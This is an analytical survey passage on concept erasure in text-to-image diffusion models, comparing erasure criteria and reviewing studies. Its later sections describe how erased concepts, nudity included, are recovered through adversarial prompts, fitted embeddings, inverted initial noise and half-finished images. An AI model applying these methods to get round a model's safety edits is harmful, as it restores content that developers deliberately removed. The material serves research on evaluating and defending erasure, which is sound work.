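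### What a model can draw without having seen it

Conversely, a model may satisfy the definition perfectly and still let a user reintroduce the concept. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make this argument for language models in *UnUnlearning*. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers from a model. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it has learned "big" and "striped" from other animals such as zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model has learned about zebras. A model that was never trained on tigers has the same weakness, so a method that only imitates such a model cannot avoid it.

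The same approach seems to apply to text-to-image models. A model trained without pictures of tigers may well produce one when prompted for "a huge orange cat with black stripes", although Shumailov and colleagues did not test image models. CommonCanvas shows that training on related pictures can be enough for a model to produce a concept, even if the user doesn't explain it.

In its defence, the definition was made for a different purpose. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy aside, and removing the influence of a person's photographs is still meaningful even if the model can draw someone similar. The objection applies when the purpose is to keep a kind of content from appearing. The retrained model is then the wrong target, because an erased model could avoid generating tigers more reliably than the retrained model does, and that improvement would count as an error under FADE.

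Ren and colleagues provide the closest evidence for images. They trained a model on photographs, then fine-tuned it on 9 to 50 paintings by a single artist (22 on average), and repeated this for 17 artists. According to 76% of participants, the fine-tuned model matched the artist's style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, but Stable Diffusion was at a disadvantage because it received only the artist's name. When both models received the same kind of fine-tuning, participants rated them about equally, even though Stable Diffusion had already been trained on vast amounts of art.

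The model learned the style through further training, which goes beyond what Shumailov and colleagues describe, namely supplying an example in a prompt. How quickly a model relearns is also a separate measure. The photographs included some art, but prior exposure to paintings made little difference to how well the model learned a new style. An erased model that exactly matched the one trained on these photographs would meet the definition, and its owner could teach it a painter's style with about twenty pictures.

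## Specifying the distribution of images after removal

Few developers have a retrained model to compare with, and some would not want to match one, since it may still generate the concept. They can instead define the erased model's target distribution of images using only the original model and some measure of whether an image shows the concept. If a prompt used to produce horses 60% of the time, the erased model has to assign that 60% to other images, and *TILDE* points out that the usual training objectives don't specify which ones.

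### The closest distribution with fewer horses

Let $E(x)\ge 0$ measure the evidence for the concept in image $x$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of prompts. The target in *TILDE* is the distribution that stays closest to the original model while keeping the average evidence at or below a limit $\delta$:

$$p^*=\arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid y))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q,\;x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}\big[E(x)\big]\le\delta .$$

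KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which FADE uses in both directions. In the direction used here, it is infinite if $p$ assigns positive probability to a set of images that has zero probability under $p_0$, so the target distribution can reweight the original model's images but cannot add new ones.

To solve the problem, replace the limit with a price $\beta\ge 0$ per unit of evidence. For each prompt the task is then to minimise the divergence plus $\beta$ times the expected evidence. Define

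$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{p_0(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},\qquad Z(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0(\cdot\mid y)}\big[e^{-\beta E(x)}\big].$$

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[E(x)]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\log Z(y).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence from $p^*$ is zero only when $p=p^*$. So $p^*$, often called a tilted distribution, is the unique solution, with $\beta$ just large enough to meet the limit. Each picture loses weight according to its evidence of the concept, and pictures with no evidence keep the same relative probabilities.

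Suppose $E$ is 1 for images of horses and 0 for all other images, and $\beta=4$. Each horse image then keeps $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%, of its weight.

| | Horse | Donkey | Empty field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the tilt, before rescaling | 0.011 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Donkeys are still three times as common as empty fields, and nobody had to name a replacement for the horse.

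The same $\beta$ has much less effect on a prompt that produces horses 99.9% of the time. After the tilt, images of horses have a total weight of 0.018 and all other images have 0.001, so about 95% of the images still show horses. In general, the tilt subtracts $\beta$ from the log odds of a horse. Reducing horses from 99.9% to 1% of images lowers the log odds from 6.9 to −4.6, which requires a $\beta$ of about 11.5.

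All prompts share one $\beta$ because the limit applies to their average, so a model can meet the limit even if nothing has been removed. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for a horse and produce one 99.9% of the time, while the other 99% never produce one. The average evidence is 0.00999. With $\delta=0.01$, the original model already meets the limit, so it is the closest permitted distribution, and it still draws a horse almost every time someone asks for one. A limit of 0.0001 would require $\beta=11.5$. A value of $\delta$ therefore means little until the developer also states $Q$, and a developer who cares about horse prompts should either make $Q$ consist of them or limit each prompt separately.

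A large $\beta$ can also reduce image quality. If a prompt produces horses 999 times in 1,000, the exception may well be a failed picture, perhaps of a horse that the detector does not recognise because its legs are fused together. With $\beta=11.5$, the target distribution raises the share of such exceptions from 0.1% to 99%. Staying close to the original model preserves quality only if that model produces good images without horses for the same prompt.

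### How close TILDE gets to its target

For its experiments, *TILDE* measures evidence with CLIP. Let $s(x)$ be the average similarity between the picture and a few short descriptions of the concept, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". The evidence is zero if $s(x)$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, and above it

$$E(x)=\kappa\big(e^{\alpha(s(x)-\tau)}-1\big),$$

where $\alpha=10$ and $\kappa$ includes the price $\beta$. The developer picks $\kappa$ by trial, so no limit $\delta$ is ever set. The choice matters a great deal. At the threshold for characters, 0.22, a picture with similarity 0.30 keeps 29% of its weight if $\kappa=1$ and 0.2% if $\kappa=5$, both of which are in the range that the paper recommends trying. If a prompt originally gave Pikachu 90% of the time, and all those pictures scored 0.30, the target would still contain Pikachu 73% of the time in one case and 2% in the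 other.

Training adds a small set of extra weights to the denoising network and takes three to five hours on one A100 GPU. At each step, the adapted network should differ from the original only by a push towards noisy arrays that are more likely to lead to low-evidence pictures. If every step meets this condition exactly, the effects multiply along the whole path and the finished pictures follow $p^*$. But the training loss compares only gradients, and the paper acknowledges that a loss of zero would not prove that the model had reached the target.

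The experiments compare the method with ten others on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each concept, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about eight images for each of 20 unseen prompts. The table shows five of the methods. CA (concept ablation) maps the concept to an anchor, UCE edits the attention layers while protecting a list of other concepts, and MACE is a more aggressive editing method. Each cell gives the figures for objects, characters and styles, in that order.

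| Method | Concept absent | Neighbour concepts still drawn | Unrelated concepts still drawn | FADE (styles only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TILDE* | 97 / 99 / 88% | 72 / 64 / 76% | 86 / 87 / 84% | 130 |
| CA | 61 / 97 / 86% | 91 / 59 / 72% | 90 / 87 / 87% | 152 |
| UCE | 62 / 92 / 29% | 87 / 57 / 93% | 83 / 67 / 87% | 138 |
| ESD-x | 77 / 98 / 70% | 58 / 23 / 71% | 78 / 55 / 82% | 200 |
| MACE | 44 / 99 / 100% | 79 / 17 / 3% | 83 / 22 / 1% | 67,370 |

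The tilted model combines strong removal with good retention better than the others, most clearly for characters. For objects, it loses more neighbouring concepts than CA and UCE, but those two leave the target object in nearly 40% of the pictures.

The FADE test improves on the one by Cho and colleagues because each reference model lacks only the style in question, rather than three styles at once, though it still starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The distance of 130 is the lowest of the eleven, but UCE came close to it with the style still in 71% of its pictures (the two averages cover slightly different sets of styles). Cho and colleagues measured distances of 84 to 108 for original models with nothing erased, so 130 is not evidence that tilting brings a model closer to the retrained one.

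Two more experiments with Pikachu give better support for the form of the target. When the researchers trained the model only to minimise evidence of Pikachu, and not to preserve the proportions among other pictures, it removed Pikachu about as well but drew unrelated concepts correctly only 33% of the time, down from 88%. Such training favours the few pictures with the least evidence. When they removed the threshold, so that training penalised even faint resemblance, the score for neighbours fell from 76% to 8%.

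Some evidence also suggests that the replacement pictures can be poor. After "banana" was erased, the tilted model's pictures had a CLIP score of 22.6 for matching the whole prompt, bananas included. A rival method, DUO, scored 29.4 even though it removed the banana from every picture. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the tilted model trained against the same CLIP network that computed the score, and pushing a picture away from "banana" also pushes it away from any prompt containing that word. Still, people should look at what such a model draws for the erased concept before concluding that it has found a reasonable substitute.

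### Making the word irrelevant

Other criteria ask whether a picture gives away the prompt. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, consider the posterior probability $p(c\mid x)$ that the prompt was the concept $c$, given the finished image $x$. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot\mid c')\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid c'))\big],$$

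where $c'$ runs over the concepts to keep and $\lambda$ is the weight on preservation. They call the objective minimalist because it aims to change an unwanted concept just enough to make it unrecognisable. It judges only the final picture, which leaves the model free to choose the steps that lead to it.

It would be natural to suppose that the best possible posterior is zero, but it isn't. By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)=p(c)\,p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, so the erasure term equals

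$$\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p(\cdot))+\log p(c),$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's distribution over pictures when the prompt is unknown. A divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when $c$ has no effect on the picture. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a dog, the best the model can do on this measure is to leave an observer believing, after seeing the picture, that there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the prompt asked for a dog.

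The distribution $p(x)$ is hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the original model's output for an empty prompt, $p_0(x\mid\varnothing)$. They then bound the divergence by a squared difference between two finished pictures that start from the same initial noise $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\big\lVert F(z,c)-F_0(z,\varnothing)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $F$ and $F_0$ stand for the whole generation process of the erased and original models. Minimising this teaches the erased model to respond to "dog" as the original responds to no prompt at all. If $c$ is a whole sentence, such as one about a man with a pistol on a motorcycle, the literal target loses the motorcycle too.

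A test of the objective on FLUX.1-schnell, a model with 12 billion weights, switched off selected neurons. Characters such as Batman still appeared in 10% of the pictures and artistic styles in 1%, although the original model produced the styles only 37% of the time. Guns, knives and drugs remained in 43%, compared with 78% to 90% for the other methods. Unprompted pictures presumably contain guns far less often than that, so the training fell well short of its target for these objects.

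Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, arrive at the same destination from a different starting point. They begin with the demand that an ideal classifier should give the concept a probability close to zero in every picture from the erased model. Bayes' rule turns this into a demand for a small ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, and they estimate the ratio by checking how much the word changes the original model's noise predictions:

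$$I(x,c)=\tfrac12\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat\epsilon_0(x_a,\varnothing)-\hat\epsilon_0(x_a,c)\big\rVert^2\,da ,$$

where $x_a$ is the picture with noise added at level $a$. They call this quantity the mutual information between the word and the picture.

The demand changes along the way. A ratio near 0 belongs to a picture that the word "dog" makes much less likely. The squared difference is smallest when the two predictions agree, and then the ratio is 1: the picture is as likely with the word as without it. The final training loss makes the erased model's prediction for the word match the original model's prediction for the empty prompt, so its optimum is

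$$p(x\mid c)=p_0(x\mid\varnothing).$$

Under this criterion, a model that has completely "erased" dogs still draws them for the prompt "dog" as often as it does without a prompt. That rate may be negligible for a rare object, but a model could satisfy the criterion for "person" and still draw people often.

Cheng and colleagues used UnlearnCanvas, which has 50 styles and 20 objects. If the fine-tuned model's unprompted pictures followed the benchmark's proportions, about 2% would show any given style and 5% any given object, and perfect erasure would produce those same rates. The classifier instead recognised the erased style in about 20% of the pictures and the erased object in about 19%, so either the training stopped short of its optimum or the classifier produced many false positives. ESD left the erased style in under 2%. For the other objects and styles, 91% to 97% of pictures were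 still correct, even though the training loss has no preservation term. Very similar concepts were preserved less well. When the researchers erased one bird species, the model drew neighbouring species correctly only 47.5% of the time.

Unprompted generation is itself a tilted distribution. Take the log of the ratio above, computed under the original model, as the evidence (it can be negative, which *TILDE* does not allow, but the algebra is the same). The tilt gives

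$$p^*(x\mid c)\ \propto\ p_0(x\mid c)^{1-\beta}\,p_0(x\mid\varnothing)^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this distribution is the original model's, and at $\beta=1$ it is exactly that of unprompted generation. Above 1 it favours pictures that the word makes less likely, as the original condition of a ratio near zero required. A developer who finds the unprompted rate of dogs too high could therefore aim for a larger $\beta$, but the result would be further from the original model.

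### An independence test in place of the retrained model

In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) apply the idea of independence to training data. They object that nobody outside a company can check a definition that refers to a retrained model, and they propose a test, called marginal unlearning, that needs only the released model and the data.

For an image generator, the test would go as follows. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a prompt from the captions of the retained images. On tails, draw it from the captions of the full collection, in which a share $\alpha$ belongs to the images to be removed. Generate a picture and show it to an observer who knows neither the prompt nor the coin. The model passes with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $G$ of possible pictures,

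$$\left|\log\frac{\Pr(\text{tails}\mid x\in G)}{\Pr(\text{heads}\mid x\in G)}\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no picture can make the observer more than 52.5% sure of either side. Since a limit on every set of pictures is hard to train for, Xu and Strohmer also offer a weaker version that caps the mutual information between the picture and the coin at some $\mu$.

Their main theorem connects this weaker version to the retrained model. Run both models on prompts from the full collection and compare the pictures by total variation distance. With a fair coin, the distance is at most

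$$\frac{\sqrt{\delta_u}+\sqrt{\delta_r}}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt{2\mu}+d_r .$$

Here $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ measure how far the erased and retrained models fall short of the best possible predictions on the retained data. The last term, $d_r$, is the distance between the retrained model's outputs on retained prompts and on the full collection. If both models do well on the retained data and the erased model's pictures give little information about the coin, the two models must behave alike overall.

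The theorem bounds only the overall distance, so it can miss a failure to remove the concept when the concept is a small part of the data. Let $\alpha=1\%$, and suppose that the model still draws a couch for every couch caption and for no other. The mutual information is only 0.0035 out of a possible 0.69, because couches are rare. With $\delta_u=\delta_r=0.01$, the theorem limits the distance to about 0.24. But couch captions are 1% of the prompts, so drawing all of them wrongly can add at most 0.01 to the distance. The bound is correct, but it can't show whether the model still draws couches, because averaging over all prompts hides the failure, as it did with the tilted distribution.

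The stricter version catches this model, since a picture of a couch proves that the coin landed tails. It may also reject the retrained model. Cho and colleagues' retrained models answered Monet prompts with a consistent red and blue watercolour. If no retained prompt produces that watercolour, anyone who sees it can tell which pool the prompt came from. Xu and Strohmer prove that a retrained model can break the limit only if its outputs change steeply enough with its inputs, and they regard such a model as badly regularised. That view is reasonable for a classifier, but an image generator is supposed to respond sharply to a few words, so it may be an exception. Their experiments cover tabular data, handwritten digits and photographs of faces, and nobody has shown how the test behaves on a text-to-image model.

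### Where a removed style goes

Definitions with different destinations can disagree about a model that no longer draws the concept at all. For the bare prompt "Van Gogh style", the destinations compare like this:

| Destination | What the erased model should draw | What a developer needs | How much of the style may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retrained model's guess | A consistent wrong style, a cooler blue in Cho and colleagues' test | A model retrained without the style | As much as the retrained model draws |
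| Tilted distribution | The original model's other pictures for this prompt, in their old proportions | A measure of evidence and a value of $\beta$ | Depends on $\beta$ and on how strongly the prompt evoked the style |
| Anchor concept | Whatever the original draws for a chosen substitute, such as "a photograph" | A substitute | The rate at the substitute's prompt |
| Unprompted generation | Whatever the original draws for an empty prompt | Only the original model | The rate without a prompt |

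Unprompted generation is the anchor method with an empty prompt as the anchor. Developers were already using empty prompts this way before anyone derived the choice from information theory. With either method, a developer can measure in advance how much of the concept would remain by running the original model on the anchor prompt and counting the images that contain the concept. Choosing a good anchor is harder because, as Cheng and colleagues note, it must differ enough from the concept to remove it, but not so much that the change damages other images.

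The tilted distribution avoids that choice, but it seems a poor fit for a painter who objects to imitation. It keeps only pictures the original model already drew for "Van Gogh style", and any that score just under the detector's threshold keep their full weight, so many will probably still look like Van Gogh to a person. An anchor such as "a photograph" moves the pictures much further from his style. The tilt is more useful to a user who still wants a sensible answer to "a farmhouse in Van Gogh style", because the remaining pictures are likely to be paintings of farmhouses. Only the retrained model's output has any connection to what the model would have been without the artist's work, so someone who objects to the training has little reason to accept the other options.

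### Rejecting and resampling

A developer can sample exactly from the tilted target without changing any weights by drawing an image $x$ from the original model, keeping it with probability $e^{-\beta E(x)}$, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. The probability of returning a given image is then proportional to $p_0(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$, which is the definition of $p^*$. This filter is more accurate than the trained model, which only approximates the target.

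The filter takes $1/Z(y)$ draws on average to produce one image. With $\beta=4$, that is 2.4 draws for the prompt that gave horses 60% of the time and 52 for the one that gave them 99.9% of the time. Reducing horses to 1% of the images for the second prompt takes about 990 draws per image.

The detector's mistakes can also dominate the filtered output. Suppose a filter rejects every picture in which it detects a horse, but misses 2% of horses. At the prompt that produces a horse 99.9% of the time, missed horses make up about 2% of all draws and pictures without horses 0.1%, so about 95% of the pictures that pass the filter show a horse. The target has the same flaw, since a picture whose horse the detector misses counts as having no evidence of a horse. A model trained towards the target with the same detector would inherit the flaw.

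Other criteria here are just as easy to meet without changing the model. A program that replaces the prompt "dog" with an empty one satisfies the mutual-information criterion perfectly. Marginal unlearning depends only on outputs, so a suitable filter could pass that test as well. Xu and Strohmer consider this reliance on outputs a strength because it lets an outsider run the audit, but it also means that passing is no evidence about the weights. In Lu and colleagues' terms, the filtered system is pure avoidance, since the model keeps its full ability to draw a horse.

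A filter may be enough for the operator of a website. Visitors can only send prompts, and the company's promise concerns the images they receive. The operator can keep that promise as well with a filter as with an edited model, and if the detector misses something, the operator can replace it without retraining the model. A filter does not work for a model that people download, because they can run the weights without it. It also does not help a person who wants their photographs to have no influence on the model.

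## Never producing the concept on any input

A limit on average leakage still allows a few prompts that produce the concept every time. The worst-case criterion closes this gap by applying the limit to each input separately. Let $U$ be a set of inputs and $p(x\mid u)$ the erased model's distribution over images for input $u$. The model meets the criterion if

$$\Pr_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid u)}\big(D(x)=1\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } u\in U .$$

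Wang and colleagues' definition has this form, with all prompts as $U$. The concept cannot occur if $\varepsilon=0$, but may occur rarely if $\varepsilon$ is above zero. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a service that generates ten million images a day could produce ten a day that show the concept, while at $\varepsilon=10^{-30}$ nobody would ever see one.

The choice of $U$ matters at least as much. It can include progressively more:

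- ordinary prompts, of the sort people write;
- all token strings, meaning anything the text encoder accepts, gibberish included;
- all embeddings, including those that no string produces;
- all initial noise, so that the user picks $z$ as well as the embedding;
- partly formed images, so that the user supplies the array $z_t$ at some step and the model finishes it.

A model that passes on one of these sets also passes on the smaller ones above it. For a prompt, the probability is taken over random noise, but if the user fixes the noise and the sampler adds none of its own, the model produces the same image every time. The probability is then either 0 or 1, so every $\varepsilon$ below 1 is equivalent to $\varepsilon=0$.

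### Prompts outside the training set

*Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) states the strict goal of erasure, which is that for every prompt $y$, no image drawn from $p(x\mid y)$ shows the concept. Its total leakage is again the average $L$, with prompts drawn from the set $C$ of everything a user might type. This set is open, meaning nobody can list it in advance. An erasure method trains on a small part of it, often templates such as "a photo of a church". If prompts with the word "church" account for 80% of the churches a model draws, and prompts about weddings, steeples and villages account for the rest, perfect erasure on the first group could leave 20% of the leakage in place.

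Since nobody can compute an average over all of $C$, Meng and colleagues bound it by its worst member:

$$L\le\Pr(\text{concept}\mid y^*),$$

where $y^*$ is the prompt most likely to produce the concept. Once training has suppressed $y^*$, some other prompt becomes the worst, so the work has to continue in rounds. Their method searches for an embedding that strongly evokes the concept, trains the model to treat it like "a photo", and searches again. It stops when the latest embedding fails a test of whether it still produces the concept.

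In their experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 49.1% of images for a standard set of risky prompts. Training against the single word "nudity" reduced this only to 41.9%. Adding the search for new embeddings, with the other settings unchanged, reduced it to 12.1%.

But 12.1% is far from zero, and after churches were erased, they still appeared in 26.2% of images generated from prompts containing the word "church", down from 85.8%. The method stopped because its search found nothing, which does not show that no input can produce the concept. A weaker search stops sooner, and when the researchers shortened the embedding from 32 positions to one, nudity remained in 19.7% of images.

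The bound equals the leakage only if all prompts are equally likely to produce the concept. A single gibberish prompt that always produces it raises the bound to 1, even if nobody ever types that prompt. The bound is therefore a reasonable way to judge a model that faces deliberate attacks, but a poor guide to what ordinary users will see.

### $10^{352}$ strings

Restricting $U$ to token strings makes it finite. Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 49,408. It reads 77 positions, two of which hold markers for the start and end. The other 75 can hold

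$$49{,}408^{75}\approx10^{352}$$

different strings. One of them must be the worst, but no search through the list will find it. A trillion computers that had each tested a trillion strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4\times10^{41}$.

Random sampling does not help much either. If $10^{300}$ of these strings produced a horse, they would make up one string in $10^{52}$, and a random test would almost certainly miss them all. An attacker who can follow the model's gradients is much more likely to find one. A single such prompt would refute the claim, so passing a random test is weak evidence for it.

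Embeddings form a continuous set, so listing them is impossible even in principle. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how well erasure holds up as the user controls more of the input. They used three methods to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One method, Receler, trains against adversarial prompts, which an attacker has optimised to bring the concept back. They then used an object detector to check for the erased class in the generated images.

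| Input | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that name the concept | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings fitted to a picture of the concept | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Initial noise fitted to a picture, with an empty prompt | – | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

All three models fail in the first row for any $\varepsilon$ below 15%, because at least one prompt must produce the concept at least as often as the average. The later rows are averages over the inputs that one search found, so the true worst case may be higher. Receler's second figure is slightly below its first, even though adding inputs cannot lower the worst-case rate. Adversarial training had blocked that search, but embeddings got past the training more than half the time, and noise almost always did.

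### Some noise for every picture

A theorem largely accounts for the bottom row. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, call a network surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They conclude that diffusion models are surjective from initial noise to output under three conditions:

- The denoising network is continuous and normalises its input, which means that it rescales the numbers to a limited range. Its prediction then has a maximum length $M$, however large the input.
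- The sampler is deterministic, so it adds no fresh noise along the way.
- The weights do not belong to an exceptional set of zero volume, which a training run would practically never hit.

The core of the proof fits into a single denoising step. Without fresh noise, the step is $z_{t-1}=a_t\,(z_t-b_t\,\hat\epsilon(z_t))$. For any target array $w$, the step gives $z_{t-1}=w$ if its input $z$ satisfies

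$$z=\frac{w}{a_t}+b_t\,\hat\epsilon(z).$$

The right-hand side never has length above $R=\lVert w\rVert/a_t+b_tM$, so it maps the ball of radius $R$ into itself. Since the map is continuous, it has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and that point solves the equation. Solving the equation at each step, backwards from the finished array, gives an initial noise that produces that array.

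For example, suppose the array is a single number, the output 3 means "horse", and each step changes its input by at most 1. An input of 10 gives an output above 3, and an input of −10 gives one below it. The output varies continuously with the input, so some input between −10 and 10 produces exactly 3, and training can only change which input does.

The same argument applies to a model retrained without horses, because the proof does not depend on training data. It even applies to a network with random weights. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in practice by finding noise from which an untrained network closely reproduced pictures of Taylor Swift. Jiang and Haghtalab give an example from language, in which a suitable input embedding made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. Every model of this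 type therefore fails the worst-case criterion in its strictest form, so the criterion cannot distinguish a good erasure from none at all.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise that the network starts with normalisation needs a small change for Stable Diffusion, whose denoising network starts with a convolution. But the network normalises just before its final layer, which bounds the prediction equally well. The argument still holds with guidance, which combines two bounded predictions. The result applies to any prompt, so some noise will make a model with horses erased draw a horse even for "a bowl of soup".

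The proof above doesn't need the premise about weights, since it works for any weights as long as the prediction is continuous and bounded. It therefore still applies when an erasure method deliberately puts the weights in a set of zero volume, for instance by setting selected neurons to zero. Jiang and Haghtalab need the exception for such sets to cover other designs, such as linear attention.

The theorem doesn't cover a sampler that adds fresh noise, because no choice of $z$ then guarantees a particular picture. But $\varepsilon=0$ is still unachievable, because fresh noise can, with probability above zero, push the array into the region from which the last step completes a horse. Deterministic samplers have the same problem when the initial noise is random. A clear picture of a horse remains one after a slight change, so a small region of noise around the right array also produces a horse,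 and a normal distribution gives every such region some probability. These models therefore can't meet the strict goal that Meng and colleagues set for prompts either, although the probability of producing a horse may be far too small to matter.

The theorem's conclusion also covers only latents, the compressed arrays that the decoder turns into pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent has 16,384 numbers and a finished picture has 786,432, so the decoder cannot produce most conceivable pictures. The theorem still matters for the usual erasure methods, because they leave the decoder unchanged and any latent that gave a horse in the original model still gives one. It would not apply to a decoder altered so that no latent gives a horse. It also would not apply to a filter on the finished images, because it concerns the network and not a program wrapped around it. Jiang and Haghtalab take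 their result as further evidence that safety training is not enough without other defences.

### How unusual is the noise?

Proving that some noise produces the concept doesn't show how hard that noise is to find or how likely it is to be drawn at random. Stable Diffusion's random noise has a length close to $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the only noise that produced a horse had length 180, the chance of drawing noise that long would be below $10^{-1000}$.

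In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs unusual noise to produce a concept that has been erased from it. They examined nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style. For each picture of an erased concept, they looked for noise from which the erased model would reproduce the picture when prompted with its caption. The copies were close to the originals, and the noise was about as likely as noise recovered for ordinary photographs. They measured how far each group of noise was from freshly drawn noise, then divided the distance for erased concepts by the distance for ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high ratio. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many models scored about the same as the unedited one, and a few scored below 1.

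They also found at least ten different noise arrays for each of several pictures, and suggest that full erasure may be intractable because a method would have to deal with all of them.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the likelihood of normally distributed noise depends only on its length:

$$-\log p(z)=\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2,\qquad D=16{,}384 .$$

An array can have length 128 and still contain a faint outline of a church, which random noise would practically never contain. The arrays seem to share some structure like this. Their average cosine distances were 0.58 and 0.69 in two examples, whereas independent draws of this size almost always have a distance within a few hundredths of 1.

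To check whether their search might be too powerful, the researchers ran it on a church picture that they had cut into small squares and shuffled. The model reproduced the shuffled picture much less faithfully than the intact one. The noise for the intact picture had a negative log-likelihood of 23,050, about two standard deviations from the average for random noise, while the noise for the shuffled picture had one of 23,890, about seven away. So the length of the noise carries some information, but one example is weak evidence.

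Xiang and colleagues later repeated the test on twelve methods with an empty prompt. They also penalised noise whose squared length fell far below what diffusion would normally give. In the three Taylor Swift examples they show, this penalty stopped the untrained network from producing a recognisable face. The erased models still reproduced nudity in 91.7% of attempts on average, churches in 89.5% and Van Gogh's style in 66.8%. Against STEREO, a method built to withstand adversarial prompts, the test recovered the tench, a fish, in 66% of attempts, while attacks through text or embeddings recovered it in at most 2%.

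These results make it harder to dismiss the earlier finding as an artefact that any network would show. But the penalty also applies only to length, and it starts at a shortfall of ten standard deviations, which random noise would reach less than once in $10^{23}$ draws. The untrained network is also an easy control to beat. A model retrained without churches would still have learned to draw stone, windows and sky, and might do nearly as well as the erased models. If it did, the test would be measuring general drawing ability, and the high rates would be weak evidence about churches in particular.

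The practical threat is even narrower, because the search in all three studies began with a picture of the concept. The person running it already had what the model was supposed to withhold. Jiang and Haghtalab make a related point about language models: an attacker who must know the harmful text in advance learns nothing from making the model repeat it. The noise is more useful to someone who wants variations on a picture. Weng and colleagues note that image-editing tools routinely recover noise from a picture before changing it, and an erased concept can pass through such a tool without anyone intending an attack. An attacker doesn't always need the erased model's weights. When Weng and colleagues computed the noise with the original model and passed it to the erased ones, the concept still appeared in 57% of images for ESD, 79% for Receler and 95% for UCE.

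### Half-finished pictures

Initial noise is the special case of a partly denoised image after zero denoising steps. Lu and colleagues had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, then had an erased model finish the image.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

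A classifier recognised the concept in 78.0% of the unedited model's images. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make images of the concept less likely, resisted best, but it also harmed unrelated concepts.

How strongly a horse in the output counts against the erased model depends on the step at which that model takes over from the original. After ten steps, the original model may already have laid out the animal. After 49 steps, any model would produce a recognisable horse, even one trained without images of horses. A criterion that covers partly formed images therefore has to specify the latest step at which the user may hand one over. Without that limit, a model can fail the criterion because of content that the user supplied.

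### Which versions a model can satisfy

For a model with an unedited decoder and no output filter, the possibilities are as follows.

| What the user controls | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or embedding, with random noise | Impossible | Possible |
| Prompt, and a seed from a finite list | Possible | Possible |
| Any initial noise, with a deterministic sampler | Impossible | Impossible |
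| Partly formed images at any step | Impossible | Impossible |

The criterion in the first row can be met with a small positive $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model ignores its embedding and treats every prompt as empty. If 0.1% of its unprompted images contain horses, it meets the criterion with $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ for every prompt and every embedding. Such a model is useless for text-to-image generation, so the difficulty is reaching a small $\varepsilon$ while preserving other concepts. Proving that a useful model meets the criterion with a small $\varepsilon$ is a separate problem. Statistical bounds on a region around the concept are a partial substitute for such a proof.

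The second row is possible because computers do not draw from a true normal distribution. A program that generates noise from a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different arrays. If a prompt yields the concept with probability $10^{-15}$ under ideal noise, most likely none of those arrays produces it. A website that lets visitors choose only a prompt and a seed could therefore satisfy $\varepsilon=0$ for that prompt, even though the theorem guarantees that some noise array would produce the concept.

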